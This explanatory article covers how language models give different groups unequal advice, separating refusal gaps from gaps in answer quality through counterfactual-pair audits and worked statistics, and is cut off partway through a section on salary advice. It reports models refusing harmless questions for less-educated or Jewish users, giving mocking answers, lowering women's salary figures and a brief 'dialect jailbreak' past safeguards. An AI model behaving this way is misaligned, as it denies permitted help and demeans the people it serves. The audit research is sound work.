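# Unequal advice from language models when no group is refused

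## What it means to answer everyone but advise some people worse

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask these chatbots many practical questions, including questions about pay. The trade publication HR Dive reported a survey of 2,131 adults in which one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate.

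Suppose two candidates for the same job have identical qualifications and experience, but one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Each asks a chatbot what salary to request. Both get a full answer, with a figure and some tactics, but the woman's figure is a few thousand dollars lower. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested a version of this case on four leading models, using 80,000 queries about otherwise equivalent candidates whose gender showed only in a first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for the men on average.

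The chatbot turned nobody away. A *refusal disparity* is a difference between groups in how often a model declines to answer, and a check for one would find nothing wrong here. The woman has run into a *quality disparity*, a difference in how good the answers are among the requests that the model did answer. (Whether a lower figure really is a worse one takes some arguing, since a candidate can also ask for too much.)

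### How the advice comes to differ

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the network and train it to predict the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the right word slightly more probable. Eventually the connections hold many regularities of written language, from spelling to the going rate for an accountant. In post-training, developers train the network further on chosen examples and reward it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Finally, they combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make the product that people use.

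When a candidate asks about pay, the model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and the probability of each word depends on all the text before it, including the candidate's name. If lower figures, or things that tend to go with lower figures, appear more often near women's names in the training text, that is enough for the model to suggest that women ask for less, even if nobody wrote a rule saying so. The model also picks words partly at random, so the same question can produce $95,000 on one run and $98,000 on the next.

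Some of the regularities that models pick up are false. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Yet *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and that nine language models trained on internet text also associate women with youth. In one of the nine, OpenAI's early GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced. Such an association could plausibly lower the salary figure a model gives a woman. Whether it did so in the negotiation audit is unknown, because, as Born and her colleagues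 point out, their design cannot trace the gap to the training text, to post-training, or to anything later.

A model can advise groups unequally only if its input contains a *demographic cue*, meaning anything that signals a group. Some users state who they are. Others paste in a résumé with their name at the top, or gave their name months ago. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores facts about a user for later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, reported that the most common entry was the user's name, which was available in about 15% of chats at the time. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, argue that memory changes the practical risk. Few people would list their sex, ethnicity and migration status in one question about pay, but a chatbot with a memory may well have collected all of it already.

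Models can also infer who a user is from dialect, or from a preference such as liking miso soup. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave three small open models thousands of simulated conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, then examined the models' answers and internal activity. Stereotyped topics alone shifted the models' representation of the user, most clearly for gender and race, and sometimes outweighed what the user had said outright. In one example, a user says he is a man and then discusses clothing design, and the model ends up treating him as a woman.

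### Fairness to the person asking

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI use *first-person fairness* to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness dealt with third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Eloundou and colleagues remark that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

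A hiring screen belongs to the third-person kind because the employer runs the system and the result affects the applicant. The result is a score or a yes or no, so an auditor can count how often each group gets a yes. Advice on pay affects the person who asks for it, and it comes as several paragraphs of prose with no yes to count. Any harm also comes through the user's own decision, for example if she asks for less and the employer agrees. For some requests, the quality of the help matters to both the user and someone else, as when Lakisha has a chatbot help her write a reference for Emily (an example from the OpenAI paper).

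First-person gaps are also harder to notice. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, and a female candidate, as Born and colleagues observe, cannot see the advice that an otherwise identical man received. An employer usually has the records needed to compare its offers to men and women.

### The counterfactual pair and its origins

Users cannot see the answer someone else would have received, so a researcher has to generate it. The usual tool is the *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that are identical except for the demographic cue. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put a short self-description, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", in front of each of 30 questions about career development. They varied age, gender and nationality to make eight versions of every question. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 70B, the two models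 they tested, refused any version, but GPT-4 hedged more in its answers to younger men, using "might" and "could" more often.

Social scientists tested employers this way long before anyone could test a chatbot. In the older American audit studies, pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority, interviewed for the same jobs with matching credentials. But coaching can't make two people identical, and the actors know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave. The method is also expensive, which keeps the number of pairs small. Written applications avoid most of these problems, and researchers in Britain began sending them out around 1970.

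The best-known of the written experiments appeared in 2004. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth records to choose distinctively white and distinctively African-American first names. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that did not suggest the intended one. Most advertisements received four résumés, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. Within each pair, the researchers randomly chose which résumé got the African-American name. They then counted invitations to interview.

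Résumés with white names got a call-back 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. A white applicant therefore needed to send about 10 résumés to get one call, and an African-American applicant about 15. The study estimated that a white name raised the call-back rate as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, so they did not close the gap.

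For 88% of the advertisements, the employer treated the two groups alike, mostly by calling nobody. Employers favored the white applicants for about 8.4% of the advertisements and the African-American applicants for about 3.5%. A single employer's choice is weak evidence of discrimination, because some choices went the other way. The evidence comes from the total, in which employers favored white applicants more than twice as often. A single pair of chatbot answers is also weak evidence, because a model can give the same user two different figures.

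The experiment had limits that name-based audits of chatbots share. It tested names, not race itself, and some employers may not have noticed the name. A name may also suggest social class as well as race, though Bertrand and Mullainathan checked mothers' education for each first name and found little relationship with call-backs. Chatbots are better subjects in one respect, because a model in a fresh session retains nothing of the previous query, so a researcher can send it exactly the same words with only the name changed. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the economists had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment.

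### Counterfactual fairness as a formula

Behind the pair stands a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed for systems that make predictions about people. Informally, a decision is fair towards someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, a predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

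for every possible output $y$, every person with features $x$ and group $a$, and every other group $a'$. The group is a value of some protected attribute, such as race or gender, and the features are everything else on record about the person. The definition also assumes background factors that nobody observes and that do not depend on the group. The subscript in $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is an instruction: keep this person's background factors, set the group to $a'$, and work out what follows. The left side is then the probability of output $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability for the same person in the other group.

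The step "work out what follows" matters because other features may change along with the group. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race even if it doesn't consider race. Leaving the group out of the calculation is not enough to make the price fair. In their simple linear version of the example, the insurer gets a fair price by using race and car color together, which lets it separate a taste for red cars from aggressive driving.

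Audits of chatbots nearly always test something narrower. Write $r$ for the request and $c$ and $c'$ for two cues; the condition is then

$$P(\text{answer} = y \mid r, c) = P(\text{answer} = y \mid r, c')$$

with $r$ the same on both sides. The two conditions can come apart. Imagine a woman who mentions her current salary, which is low because past employers underpaid her. Under the full definition, her male counterpart would have a higher salary to mention. A name swap leaves the salary where it is, so a model could pass the swap test perfectly and still carry the old underpayment into its new recommendation. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual world to compare with. Neither condition asks whether the answers are any good, either. A model that gave everybody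 the same terrible advice would satisfy both.

### Reading the size and certainty of a gap

*Effect size* is how big a gap is. For quantities such as salaries, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If a model recommends $100,000 to men and $98,000 to women on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in each group, d is 0.2 and the two sets of answers overlap by about nine-tenths. In the negotiation audit, d for the salary gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56, depending on the model.

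*Statistical significance* concerns whether chance could easily have produced the gap. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the cue made no difference, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With 100 answers per group, the $2,000 gap above gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is inconclusive. With 1,000 answers per group, the same gap gives a p-value below 0.0001. In the résumé experiment, the call-back ratio was 1.52 among the 1,124 résumés with men's names, and p was 0.0513, just short of significance. The ratio for all 4,870 résumés was slightly smaller, at 1.50, but p was below 0.0001. Because chatbot queries are cheap, an audit can be large enough to make a trivial gap significant, while a small audit can miss a gap that matters.

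Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. An audit that runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), even if the model treats everyone alike. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. Sorokovikova and colleagues used it when they told models to answer exam questions as different characters, such as a woman, a man or a refugee, and compared the scores in 720 pairings. Five differences were significant before correction and two afterwards. (They corrected within each family of characters, which is less strict than correcting for all 720.) At the usual threshold, chance alone could produce as many as 36 significant differences, so five scattered across subjects and models are no sign of a pattern. However, with a stricter threshold, an audit of the same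 size will miss more of the small but real gaps.

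## Telling refusal gaps from gaps in the quality of answers

A chatbot can help one group less than another by refusing its members more often, giving them worse answers, or both. An auditor can use two numbers for each group to work out how much of the total gap comes from refusals and how much from answer quality.

### Splitting a gap in two

Let $p$ be a group's answer rate, the share of its requests that get a *substantive answer*. That means a reply that addresses the request, as opposed to a full or partial refusal. Let $Q$ be the average quality of those answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If a refusal is worth nothing to the user, the group's average benefit per request is $pQ$. For groups A and B, the gap in benefit splits exactly into two parts:

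$$p_A Q_A - p_B Q_B = (p_A - p_B)\,\frac{Q_A + Q_B}{2} + \frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\,(Q_A - Q_B)$$

The term containing $p_A - p_B$ comes from the refusal disparity, and the term containing $Q_A - Q_B$ comes from the quality disparity.

Suppose a model answers 98% of A's requests with an average quality of 0.80, and 90% of B's with an average quality of 0.74. The benefits are 0.784 and 0.666, so the gap is 0.118. Refusals contribute 0.08 × 0.77, or about 0.062, and worse answers contribute 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056. An auditor who only counted refusals, or only graded answers, would miss about half of the gap.

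Because the formula uses averages, the auditor doesn't have to pick one group as the baseline. Refusals would contribute 0.059 if we valued B's missing answers at B's own quality, and 0.064 if we valued them at A's. The difference is small here, but it grows when the gaps in refusal rates and answer quality are both large.

Scoring a refusal as zero is an assumption that best suits harmless requests. A refusal that sends someone to a doctor should score above zero. A confident wrong answer about a drug dose is worse than no answer, so the quality scale for some topics should include negative scores. If a user wants help harassing a neighbor, the model should refuse, so $pQ$ is the wrong measure for such requests.

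### How refusals distort the comparison of answers

$Q$ can differ between groups even if the model answers the same questions equally well for both, because the questions it answers may not be the same for each group. Models mostly refuse sensitive or awkward requests, so if a model refuses B more often, the requests it answers for B may be easier than those it answers for A.

Suppose groups A and B send the same 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and the model's answers are equally good for both groups, scoring 0.90 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones. The model answers all of A's questions, so A's average is 0.70. It refuses 40 of B's hard questions, which leaves 50 easy answers and 10 hard ones, with an average of 0.83. The higher average makes B's advice look better than A's, even though no answer to B was better than A's answer to the same question and B got no answer to 40 questions.

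Refusals can also hide a gap in answer quality. If the 40 refusals stay the same but B's answers are worse on both kinds of question, at 0.78 and 0.30, B's average is 0.70, the same as A's.

With counterfactual pairs, the auditor can avoid this problem by keeping only the requests that the model answered for both members of a pair. Here, those are the 50 easy questions and the same 10 hard ones. A's average on those 60 is 0.83. The false gap disappears from the first example, and a real gap of 0.13 appears in the second. However, the result covers only questions the model answered for both groups, and these may be the ones where identity matters least.

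Another remedy is to put bounds on the missing answers by supposing first that all of them would have been useless, then that all would have been perfect. For the groups with answer rates of 98% and 90%, A's average would lie between 0.784 and 0.804 if the model had answered everything, and B's between 0.666 and 0.766. A stays ahead by at least 0.018 however good or bad the missing answers would have been. In the first of the two examples, though, with 40 refusals in 100, B's average could lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90. A's is 0.70, so the bounds don't show which group would have had the higher average.

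The auditor can also keep the refusals, score them as zero and compare $pQ$. This counts every response, but $pQ$ alone does not show whether the developer should fix the refusals or the answers, so an audit should also report $p$ and $Q$.

Scoring a refusal as zero makes sense only on a scale that measures help. Many audits measure offensive or prejudiced language instead, and on that scale a polite refusal gets a perfect mark. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a given mental health history. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused nothing. They ran seven automatic bias detectors over the replies, first without the refusals, which is common practice, and then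 with them. Without the refusals, one detector, which looks for words on a list, rated the replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, so the model's treatment of North Koreans looked better even though it had refused more of the prompts about them.

Only one detector's ratio rose, and only because its list of hurtful words includes "can", which it found in every "I can't". Refusals were also easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, Llama refused 1.76 times as often when the subject was North Korean. The researchers' search at first missed 20 refusals that spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and without those the ratio would have been 1.15.

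The study is small, and its refusals all come from one model. Kashif and colleagues point out that prompts about North Korea may also trigger refusals related to sanctions. Their main recommendation is to report refusal rates for each group and to report the content of the answers separately. But this recommendation doesn't depend on how common such gaps are.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

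Some real replies don't fit clearly into the two categories used so far, refusals and answers, and how an auditor classifies them can change the result.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two open models complete sentence fragments taken from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others he said nothing about himself but phrased the instruction in African American or Singaporean English. Qwen 3 always replied with a completion. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, and saying "I'm Black" raised the probability of failure by 7.5 percentage points compared with saying "I'm White". Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as a request to "provide the full prompt", so an auditor looking for refusals on policy grounds would have found almost nothing. Gemma may have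 failed because the fragments were unclear, but that doesn't explain why the failure rate changed with the user's stated race.

Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets users past the model's safeguards. Their counts give this limited support. Gemma evaded 630 of about 2,200 prompts when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no mention of identity. Most of the drop from 630 to 116 therefore seems to come from leaving out the self-description. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, had fewer than plain standard English. The researchers graded quality only for completed sentences, which they acknowledge filtered out the most controversial prompts for Gemma, so their quality comparison has the selection problem described above.

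Partial refusals and heavy caveats are harder to classify than full refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, count a reply as a partial refusal if it does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, an ethical warning or some element of refusal. They sorted replies automatically and had two people label 500 of them as a check. The classifier's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, was 98% for full refusals, 56% for partial refusals and 54% for compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two language models as graders. Across models and benchmarks, the graders' refusal rates for harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their rates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. They disagreed mostly about replies with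 partial disclaimers or indirect help.

Counting answers that carry disclaimers as refusals can hide a gap in refusals. In the first set of prompts that Kashif and colleagues used, the three models together gave 180 replies about Americans and 180 about North Koreans. They refused 20 times for Americans and 43 times for North Koreans. They also opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered 28 times for Americans and 8 times for North Koreans. An auditor who combined the two kinds of reply would count 48 for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, and would probably report no gap. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer.

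The hardest reply to catch looks complete but lacks the useful part. A candidate who asks what salary to request might get three fluent paragraphs about researching the market, practicing aloud and staying positive, but no figure. Nothing in the reply marks it as a refusal, and a grader who sees it alone may give it a good score. The omission becomes obvious when the grader compares it with another candidate's reply that includes a figure. An auditor can also decide beforehand what a useful answer must contain, such as a number and a reason for it, and check every reply against that list.

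Whether evasive replies count as answers or refusals can change the diagnosis while barely changing the total gap. Suppose a model gives group A 100 answers with a quality of 0.80, and gives group B 90 answers of the same quality and 10 evasive replies worth 0.10 each. If the evasive replies count as answers, B's answer rate is 100%, its average quality is 0.73, and the gap of 0.07 is entirely a quality disparity. If they count as refusals, which score zero, B's answer rate is 90%, its average quality is 0.80, and the gap of 0.08 is entirely a refusal disparity. The total is therefore often more trustworthy than the split, and an audit with many borderline replies should show the split both ways.

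### Who is asking, and whom the request is about

Most research on refusals relates only indirectly to first-person fairness, because the researchers vary who a request is about and don't specify who is asking.

Khorramrouz and Levy ran an audit of this type. They took 800 templates for malicious requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group does not deserve healthcare, and filled each with 41 groups in turn. They sent each of the resulting 32,800 prompts once to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Averaged over the models, requests targeting transgender people drew more refusals than requests targeting men or women. Among religions, the models refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims most often and those targeting Taoists least often. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were near the bottom.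 The one exception to this pattern was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not significant (p = 0.087).

All of these prompts deserved a refusal, so a higher refusal rate means better protection. The models protect some groups from abuse more reliably than others, but these results do not show how a model would treat a Mexican or a Taoist who asked for career advice.

Al Hasan and Biswas also looked at harmless requests in an audit of 21 open models with more than 7 million replies. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. A high refusal rate on harmless prompts is bad because people with a legitimate question or remark get no answer. It also comes closer to a first-person harm, because people often write about their own group. One prompt was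 from someone proud of being Jewish, and Llama 3 8B refused to respond on the grounds that the reply might be discriminatory.

Some groups appear more often in a dataset's toxic prompts, and models refuse toxic prompts more often, so those groups would show higher refusal rates even if the model ignored group labels. To correct for this, Al Hasan and Biswas computed each group's refusal rate separately for harmless and toxic prompts, then combined the two rates with the same weights for every group. The correction reached 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model.

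Other audits vary the persona that the model is asked to adopt. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to label texts as one of 15 personas would, including a Black person, a Muslim and a man. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white one and 4.3% for the man. The high rate for the white persona suggests that the models react to any mention of race, not only to mentions of minorities.

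The model and the task both affected refusals more than the persona did. When asked to rate offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less often, but Gemma 2 refused more often than Gemma. A refusal gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of a similar gap in another.

### An audit that found both kinds of gap

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, varied the person asking and measured both refusals and accuracy. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which all date from early 2024 and are now nearly three years old.

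The questions were multiple-choice, so each had a correct answer. The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions about health, law, money and other subjects. Before each question, they placed a short first-person biography that signaled the user's education, command of English and country. They also ran every question without a biography as a control, and repeated all the experiments four times. They counted any reply that endorsed none of the options as a refusal, including evasive ones.

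In one experiment, the biographies came in pairs with the same hobbies and similar wording but different levels of education. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
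| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude shows by far the clearest pattern. Its score on the science questions fell by 26 percentage points for the less-educated Iranian and only slightly for the more-educated one. GPT-4 shows no significant differences. Llama did not consistently score lower for disadvantaged users. On the science questions it did worse for the more-educated American than for the less-educated one, and on TruthfulQA it scored highest for the less-educated Iranian.

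A second experiment used male and female users from the United States, Iran and China. The more-educated users had biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students. For these users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries, while Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests. All three models lost accuracy on the science questions when users had less education. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points for every country, while Claude lost 3 to 4 points for Americans, 11 to 13 for Chinese users and about 16 for Iranians. Claude also did worse on average for women than for men on TruthfulQA. Among less-educated users, it did worse for women on both tests.

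The wording of a biography seems to affect Llama's accuracy apart from the traits it signals. Llama got 67% of the science questions right for the more-educated American in the paired experiment, but 89% to 90% for the American doctoral students, even though each biography describes an educated American.

The researchers pooled refusals across both tests and all the experiments. Claude refused 3.6% of questions in the control and 10.9% for less-educated foreign users. Its rate for every other type of user was between 3.0% and 3.8%. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% of questions for any type of user, and Llama at most 2%. The questions Claude refused to answer for less-educated users from Iran or Russia included some about nuclear power, weapons, anatomy, women's health, Judaism and the September 11 attacks.

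The accuracy figures are correct answers divided by all questions, so a refusal counts as a wrong answer. In the notation above, they measure $pQ$. Averaged over both tests and the five less-educated Iranian and Chinese biographies in the paper's tables, Claude's accuracy was about 75.7%, compared with 86.9% in the control. Based on the pooled refusal rates, about 6.4 points of this 11.2-point gap come from refusals and about 4.8 from wrong answers. The split is approximate because the refusal rates cover a slightly different set of users.

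Selection could distort that split, since Claude 3 Opus often refused questions that it answered correctly in the control. But even if it would have answered all the extra refused questions correctly, refusals would account for only 7.3 points, and about 4 points would still have to come from wrong answers. On these figures, the model probably had both a refusal gap and a gap in the quality of its answers.

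The published replies show other problems. In one case from an earlier version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), Claude declined to tell a less-educated user on what day ovulation usually occurs. It explained that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music, the interests listed in his biography. It answered correctly in the control and for all the other users. The researchers judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less-educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking. Some correct answers were also insulting, which accuracy scores do not measure. Asked about a type of diagram, Claude correctly named the bar graph, but in imitation Russian English.

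Some replies also raise doubts about what the experiment measured. Asked about investing, Claude wrote that people in "my village" do not worry about such complicated matters. In another reply, it said it knew no biology because it lacked schooling. In both cases, Claude seems to have played the person in the biography instead of answering him. The prompt did not explain what the biography was for, so a model could take it as a role to play and might get science questions wrong on purpose. That would still be a failure if a chatbot did it to a real user, but it might not happen if the biography were clearly labeled, as stored facts about a user could be.

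A more recent study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), used the user's writing itself as the cue. It gave 34 open models about 191,000 versions of real requests for help with writing, rewritten to differ in fluency. Reply quality differed substantially between the least and the most fluent versions. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror weaker vocabulary and rhetoric. A gap linked to English proficiency is therefore not confined to models from 2024. However, this comparison is less clean than changing the user's biography, because a poorly organized request also gives the model less to work with.

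### An audit with no refusals

When a model refuses nobody, $p$ is 1 for every group, the selection problem disappears, and any gap must be in the answers. In the career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each gave 30 answers to each of the eight identities, and none was a full or partial refusal. Citing a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, they start from the premise that a model's answers can carry social biases even when it answers everyone.

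The experiments ran in December 2025 and January 2026 on models that were already old. The GPT-4 version was the January 2024 snapshot that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested. Each answer had to follow a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words, with recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan. To measure tone, the researchers counted words and phrases on three lists: 18 hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 12 polite expressions, and 15 negative terms such as "unlikely". They also measured overall emotional tone with VADER, a program that scores text mainly by the emotional charge of its words.

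GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, most clearly when they were compared with older women born in the United States (p = 0.012 for US-born younger men and p = 0.033 for immigrant younger men). Llama's tone was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (p = 0.047). Taken individually, each p-value is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight identities on four measures in two models, which makes 224 comparisons. If identity made no difference, about 11 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The three results above come from a list of the eight largest gaps in sentiment and hedging, and the largest gaps in a big set of comparisons tend to look impressive even when they are noise. The p-values are uncorrected. A Bonferroni correction for all 224 comparisons would lower the threshold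 to about 0.0002, and the smallest p-value on the list, 0.012, is more than 50 times that. Bonferroni is too strict when comparisons overlap as much as these do, but a milder correction would be unlikely to make that result significant. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and call for replication.

The gap in hedging is also tiny. GPT-4 averaged 0.40 for older US-born women and 0.73 for younger US-born men. The paper defines these figures as hedges per 100 words, which would make the difference about half a word in a 150-word answer. However, the reported averages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, as one would expect from plain counts over 30 answers. In that case, the difference is a third of a word per answer, or ten extra hedges across all 30 answers. The researchers generated only one answer for each version of a question, so they also couldn't check how much the hedging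 would vary if they asked again.

Even a solid difference in hedging would be weak evidence that the advice was worse, because a "might" can reflect either timid advice or honest uncertainty. The word lists also don't measure the substance of an answer, such as which actions GPT-4 recommended or how ambitious its plan was, so a serious gap there would have gone unnoticed.

Refusal rates don't measure the quality of answers, so equal rates cannot establish equal quality. The audit supports this more basic point, but it is weak evidence that the quality of the advice differed between groups.

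## When a different answer is a worse answer, and when it is justified

Audits built on counterfactual pairs mostly rely on an argument like this one:

1. Two users differ only in the group they belong to.
2. Group membership makes no difference to the right answer.
3. The model gives the two users different answers.
4. So the model treats one of them unfairly.

The first premise can hold for a pair of prompts but fail for real users. People from two groups usually differ in other ways, such as income, savings or family duties, and a model can treat the cue as evidence about those. If a model suggests a cheaper pension plan to Lakisha than to Emily, the difference may come from a guess about Lakisha's income. The guess could easily be wrong, and the model could have requested the information instead. Some cues also carry more than group membership. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent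 Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used a first name, a plain label or an earlier chat to signal that a user was a Black man. In one example, the chat was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, which is evidence about the user's interests and budget as well as his race.

An auditor can choose questions for which group membership is irrelevant. Tonneau and colleagues used symptoms and legal problems for which the advice should not depend on the user's race or gender. Their salary questions state the job, the type of company, the city, and the user's education and experience. They can then treat a difference between groups as bias. This inference is weakest for salary, because the best figure to ask for depends on how the employer will react as well as on what the job is worth.

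The third premise also needs care, since two answers can differ in wording but give the same advice, or differ only by chance. But the biggest problem is the step to the conclusion, because a different answer isn't necessarily worse. If a model suggests one good index fund to a man and another to a woman, neither has lost anything. Identical answers can also be unfair if they suit one user and harm the other. The argument needs a further premise, that the difference leaves one user worse off, and whether that is true depends on what "worse" means.

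### Four yardsticks

The simplest test for a worse answer is factual error. If a model gets a drug dose right for one user and wrong for another, the second answer is worse.

Much advice has no single correct answer, but an auditor may be able to compare it with an expert or theoretical standard. For example, financial planners generally tell people to pay off credit cards before they invest, so the auditor can measure how far each answer departs from that rule.

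An auditor can also consider the expected outcome, meaning what will probably happen to a user who follows the advice, including how other people will react. An answer can contain stereotypes even if every fact in it is right, as Claude's bar graph answer in imitation Russian English does.

Measures of advice quality often conflict. Suppose a model correctly tells two tenants that a fee is unlawful and they can refuse to pay it. One has a long lease, while the other's landlord can decline to renew next month. The answer is equally accurate for both, but the second tenant could lose her home by acting on it. Similarly, the standard advice for a user with $3,500 in the bank and $3,500 in card debt is to pay off the debt, but if he expects to lose his job next week, he may do better to keep the cash for rent. Auditors who report "worse advice" should therefore state which measure they used,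 and preferably choose it before looking at the answers.

### Ancestry, life expectancy and seeing a doctor

Sickle cell disease is much more common among people with African ancestry than among people with northern European ancestry. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 400 people in one group and 1 in 40,000 in another, and a certain symptom is 20 times as likely in people who have it. About 1 in 21 people with the symptom in the first group will have the disease, but only about 1 in 2,000 in the second. It makes sense to recommend a blood test to the first group and not to the second, and a model that gave both the same advice would make a mistake. However, ancestry matters here only because other information is missing. If both users say they have already had the test, their ancestry adds almost no information. A first name is also much weaker evidence of ancestry than a family history.

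Women live longer than men on average, so they have more years of retirement to pay for. If a man plans for 18 years at $40,000 a year and a woman for 21, then ignoring interest, he needs $720,000 and she needs $840,000, about 17% more. Advising her to save more is reasonable. But her longer life expectancy is a poor reason to advise her to invest more cautiously, because a longer retirement gives inflation more time to reduce the value of cash. A good check is whether the fact offered to justify a difference predicts its direction and rough size.

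Who benefits also matters. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the city of Los Angeles, that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan on the grounds that women live longer on average. Such a charge takes money from a woman who may die young, whereas a woman who is advised to save more keeps the money in her own account and can ignore the advice.

A model may also tell one group to see a doctor more often than it tells another. Suppose men and women each describe the same 100 sets of symptoms, 60 of which need a doctor. The model sends women to the doctor in 75 cases, including all 60 serious ones and 15 needless visits. It sends men in 60 cases, of which 55 are serious and 5 are needless, so it misses 5 serious cases. The women's advice therefore leads to 10 more needless visits and 5 fewer missed illnesses. If a missed illness is more than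 twice as bad as a needless visit, the men are worse off; if it is less than twice as bad, the women are worse off. An auditor who knows only the two rates, 75% and 60%, cannot tell which group got the worse advice.

### Should women ask for less?

In a pay audit, Born and colleagues found that models recommend lower salary targets to women. The main defense of such advice is that employers penalize women who negotiate.

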